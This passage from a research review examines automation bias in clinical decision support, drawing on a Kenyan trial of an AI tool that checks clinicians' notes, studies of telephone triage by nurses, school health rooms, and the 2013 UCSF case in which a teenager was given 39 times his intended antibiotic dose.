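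AI Consult checks the officer's notes automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* explains that the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

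Penda added the green tick because officers were pausing to see whether a warning would arrive. It saves them time, but it also replaces silence with explicit reassurance, which makes omission errors a particular concern. When independent physicians rated the records, they found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the program's last verdict on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its last verdict on diagnosis was green. The rates for red were 68.1% and 46.2%, so the colours did carry information. (Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

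These figures show that the software missed many errors, but not that the tick caused any. The program also ran invisibly for a comparison group, so the figures include visits to officers who never saw a colour. Researchers could therefore test the tick's effect directly by taking visits where the program's first result was green and comparing the final error rates of officers who saw the tick with those of officers who did not. If the tick made officers less careful, those who saw it would make more errors. Few other systems in use could provide such good evidence on omission errors.

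At first, the officers paid little attention to warnings. In the first month of the 2025 rollout, officers with the program left 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red warning, about the same as the comparison group, whose warnings were hidden. Penda then coached the officers and told each one how her rate ranked against her colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. Before the coaching, officers with the program made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Afterwards, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors.

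Coaching therefore seems to have corrected under-reliance. Its target carries a risk, however, because the rate of unresolved red warnings falls whether an officer fixes a mistake, gives in to bad advice or rewords her notes. The share of visits that triggered a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, which could mean that officers had learned better medicine or had learned to word their notes so as to avoid warnings.

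### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the program in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and added no incentives to follow its advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and what the officers did about them.

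The physicians rated 918 of the warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. At least 521 of the other 716 responses must have involved ignoring some or all of the advice, because officers followed it fully in only 195 cases. Officers could have followed unsafe or inappropriate advice in at most 42 cases. As with the dermatology assistant CORA, people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

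That comparison leaves out errors that the program marked green, and it takes no account of how serious each case was.

An earlier version, which gave advice only when an officer asked for it, may have been less safe. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. In 62%, officers had not changed their notes after receiving advice, which would have protected some patients from bad recommendations and deprived others of good ones. Penda's audit of 100 cases earlier that year had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been less than one in a thousand, so either the program had changed or the two groups of reviewers had different standards.

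The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the program, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and at one clinic 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the program. The researchers estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

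The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The previous study had ended only four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group had probably used the program in the preceding months. Anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions or deaths to the program, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

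Officers with the program did write better records. Reviewers had about 1.7 times the odds of rating their diagnosis or treatment plan more highly. But in both Kenyan studies, reviewers judged the quality of care from notes that the program had helped to shape, and in the trial officers could copy its suggestions into them. The higher ratings may therefore reflect better care or just more complete notes. In the earlier study, ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the program, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. OpenAI funded that study, and its employees were among the authors. OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing the trial, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

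### Children in the Kenyan studies

Of the trial's patients, 38% were under 18 and 23% were under five, so it provides some of the most direct evidence on children's care. Among children under five whom the researchers assessed for acute malnutrition, officers with the program diagnosed it in 49 of 130 (38%), and officers without the program diagnosed it in 43 of 120 (36%). Officers with the program referred 34% to a nutritionist, compared with 29% for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. A model that reads only the notes cannot detect thinness directly, and the notes may contain no sign of it if the officer has not measured the child.

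The earlier study found a higher risk of treatment errors in younger patients, so children may have the most to gain from a second check. A clinical officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she would have sent one child home if the program had not warned her. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The case shows that a warning can help a child, but not how often this happens, or how often the program shows a green tick when the officer has missed a diagnosis.

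Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the program's effect on treatment failure varied with age. But if children's treatments failed at about the overall rate, the trial had only about 75 failures among its 3,553 children, far too few to detect a modest benefit or harm.

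## Telephone triage and school health rooms: observation, surveys and interviews

In the Kenyan clinics, AI Consult checked every officer's notes automatically. But a telephone triage program gives advice only after a nurse chooses a protocol, so the advice depends partly on the nurse's first impression of the child. Researchers have studied telephone nurses' decisions in hundreds of thousands of real calls, many of them about children. There is less evidence from schools, and most of it concerns what staff think of their tools.

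### How a triage call runs

Many of the children's protocols in use today go back to Barton Schmitt, a Colorado paediatrician who began writing them in 1988. In *Telephone Triage Case Studies*, a set of training slides for school nurses, Kaleugher, VanArsdel and colleagues (2026) count 355 of his protocols for use after hours and 259 for office hours. Their call centre, at Children's Hospital Colorado, took 335,979 calls in 2025. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telephone Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2019) describes the protocols as decision-support tools and notes that most users are registered nurses with extra training.

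ClearTriage's *Software User's Manual* (2025) explains how a nurse works through these protocols in one commercial program. As a vendor's manual, it describes the intended use, which nurses may not follow.

The nurse first listens to the parent, types some notes and searches for a protocol by symptom. If the child has several symptoms, she should choose the most serious. If none is serious, she should choose the one most likely to need a doctor, such as earache rather than a cough. If she still cannot decide, the manual suggests asking the caller which symptom is most worrying. She should open the fever protocol only if the child has no other related symptom, because the other protocols include questions about fever where it matters.

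The questions then appear in groups, one for each level of urgency, with the most urgent first. The nurse must answer "no" to every question in a group before she moves to the next. The first "yes" determines the suggested level, and she can stop there. If a parent hangs up halfway through, the nurse has already asked about the most dangerous possibilities.

To raise or lower the level, she clicks a pencil icon, picks another level and gives a reason. The call note keeps the program's suggestion and her decision.

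She can rule out a question without asking it if the parent's story or the medical record has already answered it. In one version of the program, a single button answers "no" to a whole group of questions. In another, she ticks only the first "yes", and the program adds a statement that all the more urgent questions were negative. Someone auditing the call from the note alone cannot tell whether she asked those questions or assumed the answers.

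### An itchy boy after lunch

A case in the Colorado slides shows how much depends on the first impression. A teacher sends a fifth-grade boy to the school nurse because he keeps scratching his cheek. He has been itching since just after lunch and has raised red patches on his cheek and inner thighs. He has no fever, but while taking his temperature the nurse gets close enough to hear him wheeze and notices that he is not speaking in full sentences. The boy mentions that a classmate traded him a Reese's cup, which contains peanuts. Kaleugher and colleagues class hives with wheezing or difficulty breathing as an emergency.

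If the nurse had opened a protocol for itching as soon as the boy walked in, everything the teacher reported would have supported that choice. A well-written itching protocol has a question about breathing near the top, so it could still have caught the problem. But the boy was on his feet and chatting about his lunch, and a nurse across the room might have answered "no" without listening to his chest. The program would then have moved to the milder levels and might have suggested sending him back to class. Each later answer could have been correct, and the record would have shown no override.

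The software has turned the nurse's first impression into a recommendation. This is not exactly an error, but she may take the recommendation as independent confirmation that the boy is well. That would be a form of automation bias, because she would be relying on the program for a check it cannot make.

### Different nurses, different answers

Wachter (1999), in *Pediatric telephone triage protocols*, tested how consistently nurses apply such protocols. Someone playing a parent phoned 12 paediatric emergency nurses with the same 15 breathing problems, and the nurses chose from nine protocols from a commercial triage tool. Their agreement on urgency was barely better than chance (κ = 0.11). The nurses used an average of three different protocols for the same case.

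The choice of protocol explains only part of this variation. Nurses who opened the same protocol for the same child still reached up to four different levels of severity. Their average severity ratings did not clearly differ, so they seem to have disagreed about which children were ill, rather than some nurses being more cautious than others. However, a comparison of 12 nurses could easily have missed a real difference in caution.

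Five of the 12 admitted deliberately departing from a protocol at least once. California Healthline's *ER TRIAGE PROTOCOLS*, a news summary, reports that the researchers expected more departures in real life, because no patient was at risk in the experiment.

A Belgian study by Brasseur and colleagues found much better agreement. Ten emergency nurses chose from 53 protocols for patients of all ages. They picked the same protocol as a panel of experts in 94.1% of calls just after their training and in 98.7% three to six months later. *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this study and six others. Two of the seven were about children's calls.

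The two results are hard to compare, partly because κ corrects for chance agreement and a plain percentage does not. Wachter's cases also all involved breathing problems, so several protocols could fit the same child, whereas most of the Belgian callers probably had a complaint that pointed to one protocol. Nurses may choose a protocol reliably when the complaint is clear, but much less reliably when a child has a cough, a wheeze and a fever.

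The choice of software might matter too. In another study in the review, researchers gave 119 low-urgency cases to nurses using four programs. The share of cases sent to an emergency department ranged from 22% to 44%. But only one nurse used each program, so the variation could come from the software, the nurses or both.

Nurses using the same software can differ widely in how often they judge a call to be urgent. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, analysed 177,786 calls handled by nurses using a program called Odyssey. The median nurse decided that the patient needed care within six hours in 55% of calls. The figure was below 38% for a quarter of nurses and above 70% for another quarter.

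The researchers then adjusted for the patient's age, sex, neighbourhood and main symptom, and for the service and the time of the call. Among the middle 95% of nurses, the odds of choosing urgent care were 55 times higher for the nurses most inclined to choose it than for those least inclined. If the range is centred on the median nurse, a nurse at the bottom would choose urgent care for about 14% of similar calls and a nurse at the top for about 90%. The records did not show how ill each patient was, so some of the gap may come from differences in the calls.

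Such variation makes it unlikely that the nurses were all mechanically following the program. They may have overridden its advice, or steered it through the questions they opened and the answers they entered. The study reports the level each nurse finally selected but not the level Odyssey recommended, so it cannot show which they did. Researchers who interviewed nurses at NHS Direct, an English telephone service, found that they did both. An override log would not capture the steering. Even a nurse who steers the program in most calls may accept its advice too readily in others.

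### More often down than up

Most callers in the English study had already spoken to a call handler without clinical training, who had used a different program, NHS Pathways. Sexton and colleagues compared the call handler's result with the nurse's in 98,946 calls. The nurses lowered the urgency in 74%, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. When the first result was care within an hour, they lowered it in 92% of calls, including 17% in which they lowered it to self-care or no urgency. They were more likely to lower the urgency for children aged two to four than for middle-aged adults (odds ratio 1.35).

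These nurses showed little deference to the first result, but it came from someone else using another program, not from the advice on their own screens. They had also spoken to the patient again, and a toddler's fever, for example, might have come down in the meantime. The researchers had no information on what happened to the patients, so nobody knows how many of the changes were right.

The 12% may matter more for safety than the 74%. Of the calls first assigned to care within 24 hours, nurses raised 9% to care within two hours or less. Chest pain and breathlessness were the symptoms most likely to lead to a more urgent level of care.

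Emergency physicians in the American Midwest also lowered the urgency recommended by the triage program more often than they raised it. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) followed a Mayo Clinic telephone line whose nurses use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols and can ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. Nurses asked for one in 15,196 calls about patients of all ages. The physicians agreed with the program in 56% of these calls, chose a lower urgency in 34% and chose a higher one in 10%.

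The program was not necessarily wrong in the other 44%. Nurses chose which of the line's more than 400,000 annual calls to refer. The hospital encouraged them to refer calls when the program advised immediate care, as it had in 73% of the referred calls, so the physicians had more room to lower the urgency than to raise it. Of the patients whose urgency the physicians lowered, 32% still went to an emergency department within three days, and 92% of those went home from there. Of the patients whose urgency they raised, 73% did so, and 88% of those went home. Some patients who went home may still have needed the visit, and the researchers did not measure deaths or missed diagnoses.

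*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* comes closer to measuring whether decisions were correct. A panel of 24 physicians listened to recordings of 1,294 Danish out-of-hours calls. They judged that nurses using decision support software had set the urgency too low in 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses set it too high in 9.1% of calls, significantly more often than the general practitioners. This pattern is what one would expect from software that errs on the side of caution, although nurses and doctors also differ in other ways.

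If a program tends to overstate urgency, a nurse who follows it without thinking will mostly err by sending children to hospital who could have stayed at home, and their families will spend a night in a waiting room. The calls where the program sets the urgency too low are fewer but more dangerous. A nurse who spends most of her shift lowering urgency levels might become less alert to calls where she needs to raise them, though none of these studies tested this.

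### The school health room

School nurses often cover several schools. Campo, Miovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Formative Evaluation of a Student Symptom Decision Tree for COVID-19*, describe Orange County, California, which has about 475,000 pupils in just over 600 schools and more than 2,000 pupils per credentialed school nurse. Schools there average roughly 790 pupils, so each nurse covers two or three. If nurses divided their time evenly, each school would have one for about two days a week.

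When the nurse is not in the building, someone else has to decide whether a child can wait, regardless of what the law allows that person to do with clinical software. Even when the nurse is there, she often relies on what other staff have noticed. In the Colorado cases, a teacher sends her a boy who is itching, a cafeteria assistant sends a girl who feels warm, and somebody reports an unresponsive child over a walkie-talkie.

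During the pandemic, a local group of doctors, academics and educators gave Orange County schools a flow chart, the Student Symptom Decision Tree. Staff used it to make decisions about possible COVID-19 based on a pupil's symptoms and contacts. In February 2022, Campo and colleagues surveyed 104 nurses and administrators and received 56 replies (54%), three-quarters of them from nurses. Two-thirds of respondents used the chart at least six times a week, 95% found it helpful and 71% found it usable. Some complained that it was crowded and hard to follow.

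Frequent use of the chart is not evidence of automation bias, because 77% of respondents said their school had a policy of using it. The survey did not test whether the resulting decisions were right. It also went to schools that had already received guidance from the group behind the chart, which may have made the answers more favourable.

The chart was designed to stop an infection from spreading, not to judge how ill a child is. A pupil with a headache after a fall might have no symptoms of COVID-19 and so be allowed to stay at school. A busy administrator could take that result as reassurance about the headache, and a survey about usefulness would not detect this omission error.

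The Colorado trainers also teach school nurses to use ChildrensMD, a free app for parents that draws on the call centre's protocols. Like ClearTriage, it has dose tables for common medicines, in which the nurse looks up the child's weight or age. These product descriptions do not show how accurately school staff use the tools. A school may have no recent weight for a child, and a dose based on age can be wrong for a child who is unusually small or large.

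A table or summary of a pupil's record leaves out any information that nobody has entered. In another of the Colorado cases, a third-grader sits on the playground, staring and unresponsive. The nurse has to contact the family to learn that he may have accidentally had an extra dose of his ADHD medicine that morning.

### Stated caution and actual decisions

Researchers have asked many nurses whether they trust software, but have seldom compared the answers with the same nurses' decisions. O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues (2007) made this comparison at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health service, in *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*. Of the 464 nurses sent a questionnaire, 265 (57%) replied. The researchers matched 211 of them to 231,112 calls from six months of 2005, about 29% of which concerned children aged 15 or under.

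The nurses advised self-care in 16% of calls, and the tenth of nurses who advised it most did so three times as often as the tenth who advised it least. The researchers expected nurses who disliked risk to advise it less often, because a patient told to self-care would see no health professional. One questionnaire item read that an NHS 24 nurse "must not take any risks with physical illness".

| Nurse's response | Nurses | Odds of advising self-care, relative to those who strongly agreed |
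|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 58 | 1.00 |
| Agree | 97 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 21 | 0.95 |
| Disagree | 32 | 1.02 |

Stated caution did not predict behaviour. The odds do not rise steadily down the table, and nurses who rejected the statement advised self-care about as often as those who strongly agreed with it. Opinions about the software predicted behaviour slightly better. For example, nurses who disagreed that they preferred using an algorithm to assessing calls alone had 1.69 times the odds of advising self-care compared with those who strongly agreed, although only 13 nurses strongly agreed. O'Cathain and colleagues found the overall evidence inconsistent and unconvincing.

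This does not prove that attitudes are irrelevant, because the questionnaire may have measured them poorly. Answers to related questions were not very consistent with each other, and when the researchers tried out the questionnaire, nurses said some items were hard to answer because their calls varied so much.

Nurses can also mean opposite things by "caution". In the earlier interviews at NHS Direct, some nurses saw the software as a safety net, and some of those thought following it was the low-risk choice. Another nurse might show caution by overriding it whenever a mother sounds frightened. Both could tick "strongly agree" and then give different advice about the same child.

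People are also bad at reporting their own over-reliance. A nurse who accepts a wrong urgency level from the program usually believes it is right, so she can honestly report that she never follows the program blindly. She also has time to think when she answers a questionnaire, but with six parents waiting she may skip the question about breathing, even if she sincerely believes in checking.

Recent surveys about AI have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in nursing* (El Arab, Alshakihs and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies with about 10,290 participants, and 28 of the studies were surveys at a single point in time. Half of the studies covered only students, and none came from the Americas or western Europe. Nurses were generally hopeful but worried about safety and errors, and wanted AI to support their judgement without replacing it. In one study, a workshop raised the share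 of nurses with positive attitudes from 26% to 82%, but three months later it had fallen to 64%. Attitudes that can change this much in a few months are a weak guide to what a nurse will do on a given shift. El Arab and colleagues call for research that links survey answers to records of use and to patient safety.

In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive-care nurses at six hospitals in Egypt and interviewed 14 of the 20 they invited. The nurses found AI tools helpful for alerts and for reviewing information, but themselves raised concerns about trust, training and relying on the tools too much. The reported response rate of 95.5% is the share of questionnaires that were complete (210 of 220). It does not show that the nurses were typical, because they were a convenience sample. The researchers had neither logs of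 how the nurses used the tools nor the names of the products.

A broader review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), found only two randomised or quasi-experimental studies among 38. Much of the evidence came from perceptions, simulations, prototypes or single sites.

### Which findings carry over to school nurses

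The automation-bias experiments described earlier tested doctors, radiographers and medical students, and the Orange County survey did not measure accuracy. Any estimate of automation bias among school nurses therefore depends on results from other groups.

The difficulty of choosing a protocol probably carries over well to school health rooms, because Wachter's nurses specialised in children and a school nurse also starts from somebody else's description of the problem. When the child is in front of her, she can watch him breathe, which a telephone nurse cannot do. She loses that advantage when staff ring from another of her schools, and is then doing telephone triage with a caller who, unlike a parent, may know little about the child's history.

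The differences between users seen in telephone triage should also appear in schools, and may be wider there. Islam and colleagues describe a British study in which nurses used the same software for calls about children. Nurses with specialist children's training resolved non-urgent medical problems without further referral almost twice as often as general nurses, and spent nearly two minutes less per call. The school nurses, principals and secretaries who share a flow chart differ far more in background than those two groups of nurses.

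The English nurses' habit of lowering urgency is a poor guide to what school nurses will do. The English nurses were revising a cautious first result, whereas a school nurse usually has no earlier result to revise. She may also prefer to send a doubtful case home, since she cannot watch the child overnight. Hospital doctors' high override rates are also a poor guide, because those doctors had already decided what to prescribe, while a nurse usually opens a protocol to get help with a decision.

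The X-ray experiments may be most relevant to the staff who stand in for the nurse. Less experienced readers accepted more wrong advice, and even they had some training in reading the images. A school secretary with a flow chart may have no clinical judgement to check it against. If the chart is wrong for a particular child, the child's safety may depend on whether she rings the nurse anyway.

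## Incident reports: a 39-fold overdose in a children's hospital

Call records and surveys can show how nurses usually work, but not how one wrong instruction gets past several trained people and reaches a child. A detailed account of a single incident can. The best-known case in children's care happened in 2013 at Benioff Children's Hospital, part of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where a 16-year-old boy swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). (He is not the Wachter who tested telephone protocols in 1999.)

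The boy, whom the book calls Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and bowel problems. He had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic, Septra, twice a day.

### One number, two units

Septra combines two drugs, and doctors usually state the dose in terms of one of them, trimethoprim. A double-strength tablet contains 160 milligrams of trimethoprim, according to a UCSF dosing page.

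According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, Salber's (2015) review of the book, the error began when the pharmacist asked the resident, a junior doctor, to change her original order to 160 milligrams, exactly one tablet. The resident typed 160, but the order screen had kept the unit from her original entry, milligrams per kilogram, so the program recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed.

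Intended dose: 160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 1 tablet

Recorded dose: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The weight in this calculation was worked out from the number of tablets. Because the dose and the tablet strength were both 160, the number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms. When a program treats a total dose as a dose per kilogram, it multiplies the dose by the child's weight. The same error would give a three-kilogram newborn three times the right dose. That could still be dangerous, but a little extra liquid in a syringe looks far less odd than a cup full of tablets.

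EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, explains the unit differently, saying that the program defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kilograms. Both explanations may be true. The boy weighed 38.5 kilograms, just under the limit, so the first order would have opened in milligrams per kilogram and the second would have kept that unit.

The resident knew the dose she wanted and typed the right number. She had no wrong advice to follow, so this step was a display failure rather than an example of automation bias. It happened while she was making a correction that another safety check had prompted.

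### Two correct warnings

In IHI's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter says that the program showed overdose alerts to the doctor and the pharmacist, and that each clicked out of theirs. The order was for 40 times the recommended single dose. The drug's label, as reproduced in NDCList's *Dosage And Administration Section*, recommends 8 milligrams of trimethoprim per kilogram a day for children with urinary or ear infections, split into two doses.

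At the time, UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists received 160,000. Even a routine order for paracetamol every four hours set off an alert, according to *The Doctor*, O'Reilly's extract from the book. The resident had other sick children to see and assumed this alert was "yet another annoying one", in Wachter's words, quoted by EyeWorld. She had used the same software in medical school, so she was probably not struggling with an unfamiliar screen.

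This fits alert fatigue well. She had also just changed the dose at the pharmacist's request, and may have dismissed the alert because she believed the change had solved any problem with the dose.

The pharmacist's approval was supposed to be a separate safeguard. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, another extract, explains that no children's order could go straight from doctor to nurse. The pharmacist worked in a cramped room with three colleagues, and the hospital's pharmacists together received more than 5,000 alerts a day. He had asked for 160 milligrams, and the order that came back contained the number 160, but the unit and the resulting total were wrong. He probably dismissed the warning because of alert fatigue, though seeing the number he expected may also have made it easier to dismiss.

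Neither showed automation bias here, because they rejected the software's correct advice. But the hospital's next safeguards relied on their approval as evidence that the order was right.

### The robot

UCSF had installed a dispensing robot in 2010 for $7 million. It took medicines from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packages and fastened the packages together with plastic rings. For this order, it collected 38½ tablets on about half a dozen rings. Technicians then sorted the packages by ward. On his blog Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist as explaining that pharmacists no longer had to check the robot's work because the hospital had paid so much for its accuracy.

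The robot packed exactly what the order specified. A person checking its work, even if assigned only to catch a wrong drug or a miscount, would also have seen the enormous quantity. When the hospital removed that check, it lost a chance to notice a wrong order as well as a wrong package. If this was automation bias, it affected the hospital's planning rather than any decision made that day.

Wachter believes that a technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped halfway and asked what was going on. That is plausible, but people collecting a drug by hand can also fail to notice that the amount is far too large. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to give the dose. The patient died within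 minutes of the infusion.

### The nurse and the barcode

The nurse had worked at the hospital for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, and was covering a ward she did not know. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets (accounts vary between 38½ and 39). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him.

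A barcode check compares the scanned medicine with the order. It can catch the wrong drug, the wrong patient or a quantity that differs from the order, but it does not test whether the order suits the child. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), a podcast interview, Wachter says that at this stage the barcode's job is "to defend the order". When the nurse scanned one tablet, the correct dose, the system indicated that 38 more were due. If she had stopped there, it would have recorded an underdose.

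*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) catalogues the ways hospital staff bypass such scanners. This nurse used hers as the hospital intended, so stricter compliance with scanning would not have helped the boy.

She had noticed the problem and tried to check it, but the scan she used could not detect it. That is automation bias in the sense used here, because she relied on the scan instead of checking the dose. It was not complacency, because she was still paying attention. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) describes a similar case involving a large dose of insulin, in a patient not described as a child. The system confirmed the patient, the drug and the dose, and the nurse gave the insulin. Uneasy, she then looked through his records, found that his usual dose was 10 units,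 and treated him in time to prevent serious harm.

The nurse in San Francisco was also reassured by her colleagues' involvement. She told Wachter that she knew the order had gone through a doctor and a pharmacist. He also writes that she was reluctant to look foolish and felt she did not have permission to stop the process. If she would have deferred to a handwritten order from the same two colleagues, the scanner made little difference. That is a real possibility given the experiment described earlier, in which wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

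The boy knew his usual dose and might have objected. However, Salber reports that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so the quantity may have seemed normal to him.

Wachter explains the accident with the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. The safeguards also affected one another. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one wrong order in ten and check independently, one wrong order in 1,000 gets past all three. If the pharmacist and the nurse instead accept whatever the doctor has signed, one in ten gets through. UCSF's safeguards probably fell between these extremes.

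### What happened afterwards

The first signs of the overdose were anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that the boy felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

UCSF did not fire any of the staff and decided to discuss the case openly. The staff, the boy and his mother agreed to help Wachter tell it. When Lean Blog's host asked him about the aftermath, Wachter described this openness but did not mention any change to the dose field, the alerts or the robot. UCSF School of Nursing's *A Voyage Without a Map* reports that in 2014, UCSF researchers counted 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. The alarms came from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units, so the count did not cover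 warnings about children's doses, although writers often cite it alongside the overdose.

The hospital may have helped other hospitals look for the same flaw by being open about the overdose. But its openness does not show which change would have prevented the error. The hospital would need to publish what it changed, and how many dosing errors it found before and after, to show that.

### Other children's cases

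In AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a triage nurse entered a toddler's weight of 25 pounds as 25 kilograms, and nobody else in the emergency department noticed. The child, who was being treated for a skin infection, received four doses that were too large but had only mild diarrhoea. The mother, a medical student, asked a doctor to recalculate the dose, and the doctor reduced it to 113 milligrams. Twenty-five pounds is about 11.3 kilograms, so the corrected dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram. At that rate, a 25-kilogram child would have received 250 milligrams.

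Here the electronic record passed on a wrong weight, and staff used it even though the child in front of them was plainly not that heavy. This could be automation bias, though a wrong figure on a paper chart might have misled them too. The parent caught the mistake, but few parents have her medical training.

An electronic order can also repeat an error with each dose. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2021 bulletin from England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch about a four-year-old with a blood clot after a heart procedure. Her doctors had agreed on 100 units per kilogram of dalteparin, a blood thinner, twice a day. A junior doctor prescribed it through the hospital's electronic system, and she received five doses over three days, each ten times the intended amount. After the first dose, the order may have looked like an established treatment, making later nurses less likely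 to question it.

The program's calculation can also be wrong. *Information technology cannot guarantee patient safety* discusses a paediatric case involving a dose spreadsheet on a handheld computer. That version of the spreadsheet program could not limit doses automatically, and it could not lock cells, so a user could delete or mistype a formula. The article recommends that a doctor and a colleague both check such calculations. A colleague who only reads the result off the same screen would add little protection.

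These cases all come from hospitals, and none involves a language model. There seems to be no comparable published report from a school health room.

### What a single case can establish

The Septra overdose shows that an order can pass a doctor, a pharmacist, a robot, a nurse and a barcode scan and still be 39 times too large. A hospital with a similar order screen can test whether the same thing could happen there, without waiting for statistics. The case doesn't show how often such errors happen, or whether the software prevents more overdoses than it causes. Wachter believes that computers make care safer on balance, but he bases that on much more than this case.

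Incident databases contain more cases, but they have a similar weakness. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 1,291 reports of errors involving patients' weights, of which 300 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. Three-quarters of the reported errors reached the patient, but the share among all weight errors may be lower, because staff who correct a weight on the spot may never report it. The reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many weights staff recorded correctly over the same period.

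Dramatic errors are probably over-represented too. The overdose of thirty-nine tablets, which was followed by a seizure, led to an investigation and a book. A newborn who received three times the right dose and recovered might not have appeared in any report.

Hindsight makes the warnings in such a story look clearer than they were. Readers of the book know which alert mattered, but UCSF's doctors received about 1,000 on an average day. The nurse cried when she told Wachter that she had thought what a good kid the boy was to take all those pills. At the time, she had reasons to dismiss her doubt, because two colleagues had given their approval, the packages were sealed and the scan was successful. She may also remember the doubt as stronger than it was because she now knows what followed.

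Retellings of the case can introduce errors. EyeWorld reports that the pharmacist prescribed the drug, but the resident did. Wachter told Lean Blog that everybody knew the boy's usual dose, but the nurse probably did not, having imagined that a research programme explained the order. Nearly all the published versions are based on Wachter's interviews, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

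To estimate how often children receive such overdoses, researchers need to search all of a hospital's orders, including those that nobody reported. Kirkendall, Kouril and Dexheimer (2016), in *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events*, linked prescribing alerts to records of the medicines patients received, so they could find overdoses that staff had given despite a warning, including unreported ones. This method would miss any overdose that triggered no alert.

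## Tests of software design that keeps the professional checking

The nurse in San Francisco doubted the 39 tablets and scanned one to check, but the scanner could only compare the tablet with the order. Designers of clinical software can try to give people like her a better check by asking for their own answer before showing the program's, explaining the advice, withholding it when it is doubtful, or changing how it appears on the screen. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, mostly with doctors judging written cases or images of adults. None of the experiments described here tested a design on school nurses. The newborn X-ray study included children's doctors, but they chose when to open a heatmap, so the study could not show whether heatmaps help.

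### Asking for the professional's own answer first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the program's can compare the two, and if they differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. If she sees the program's answer first, she may never form a separate view.

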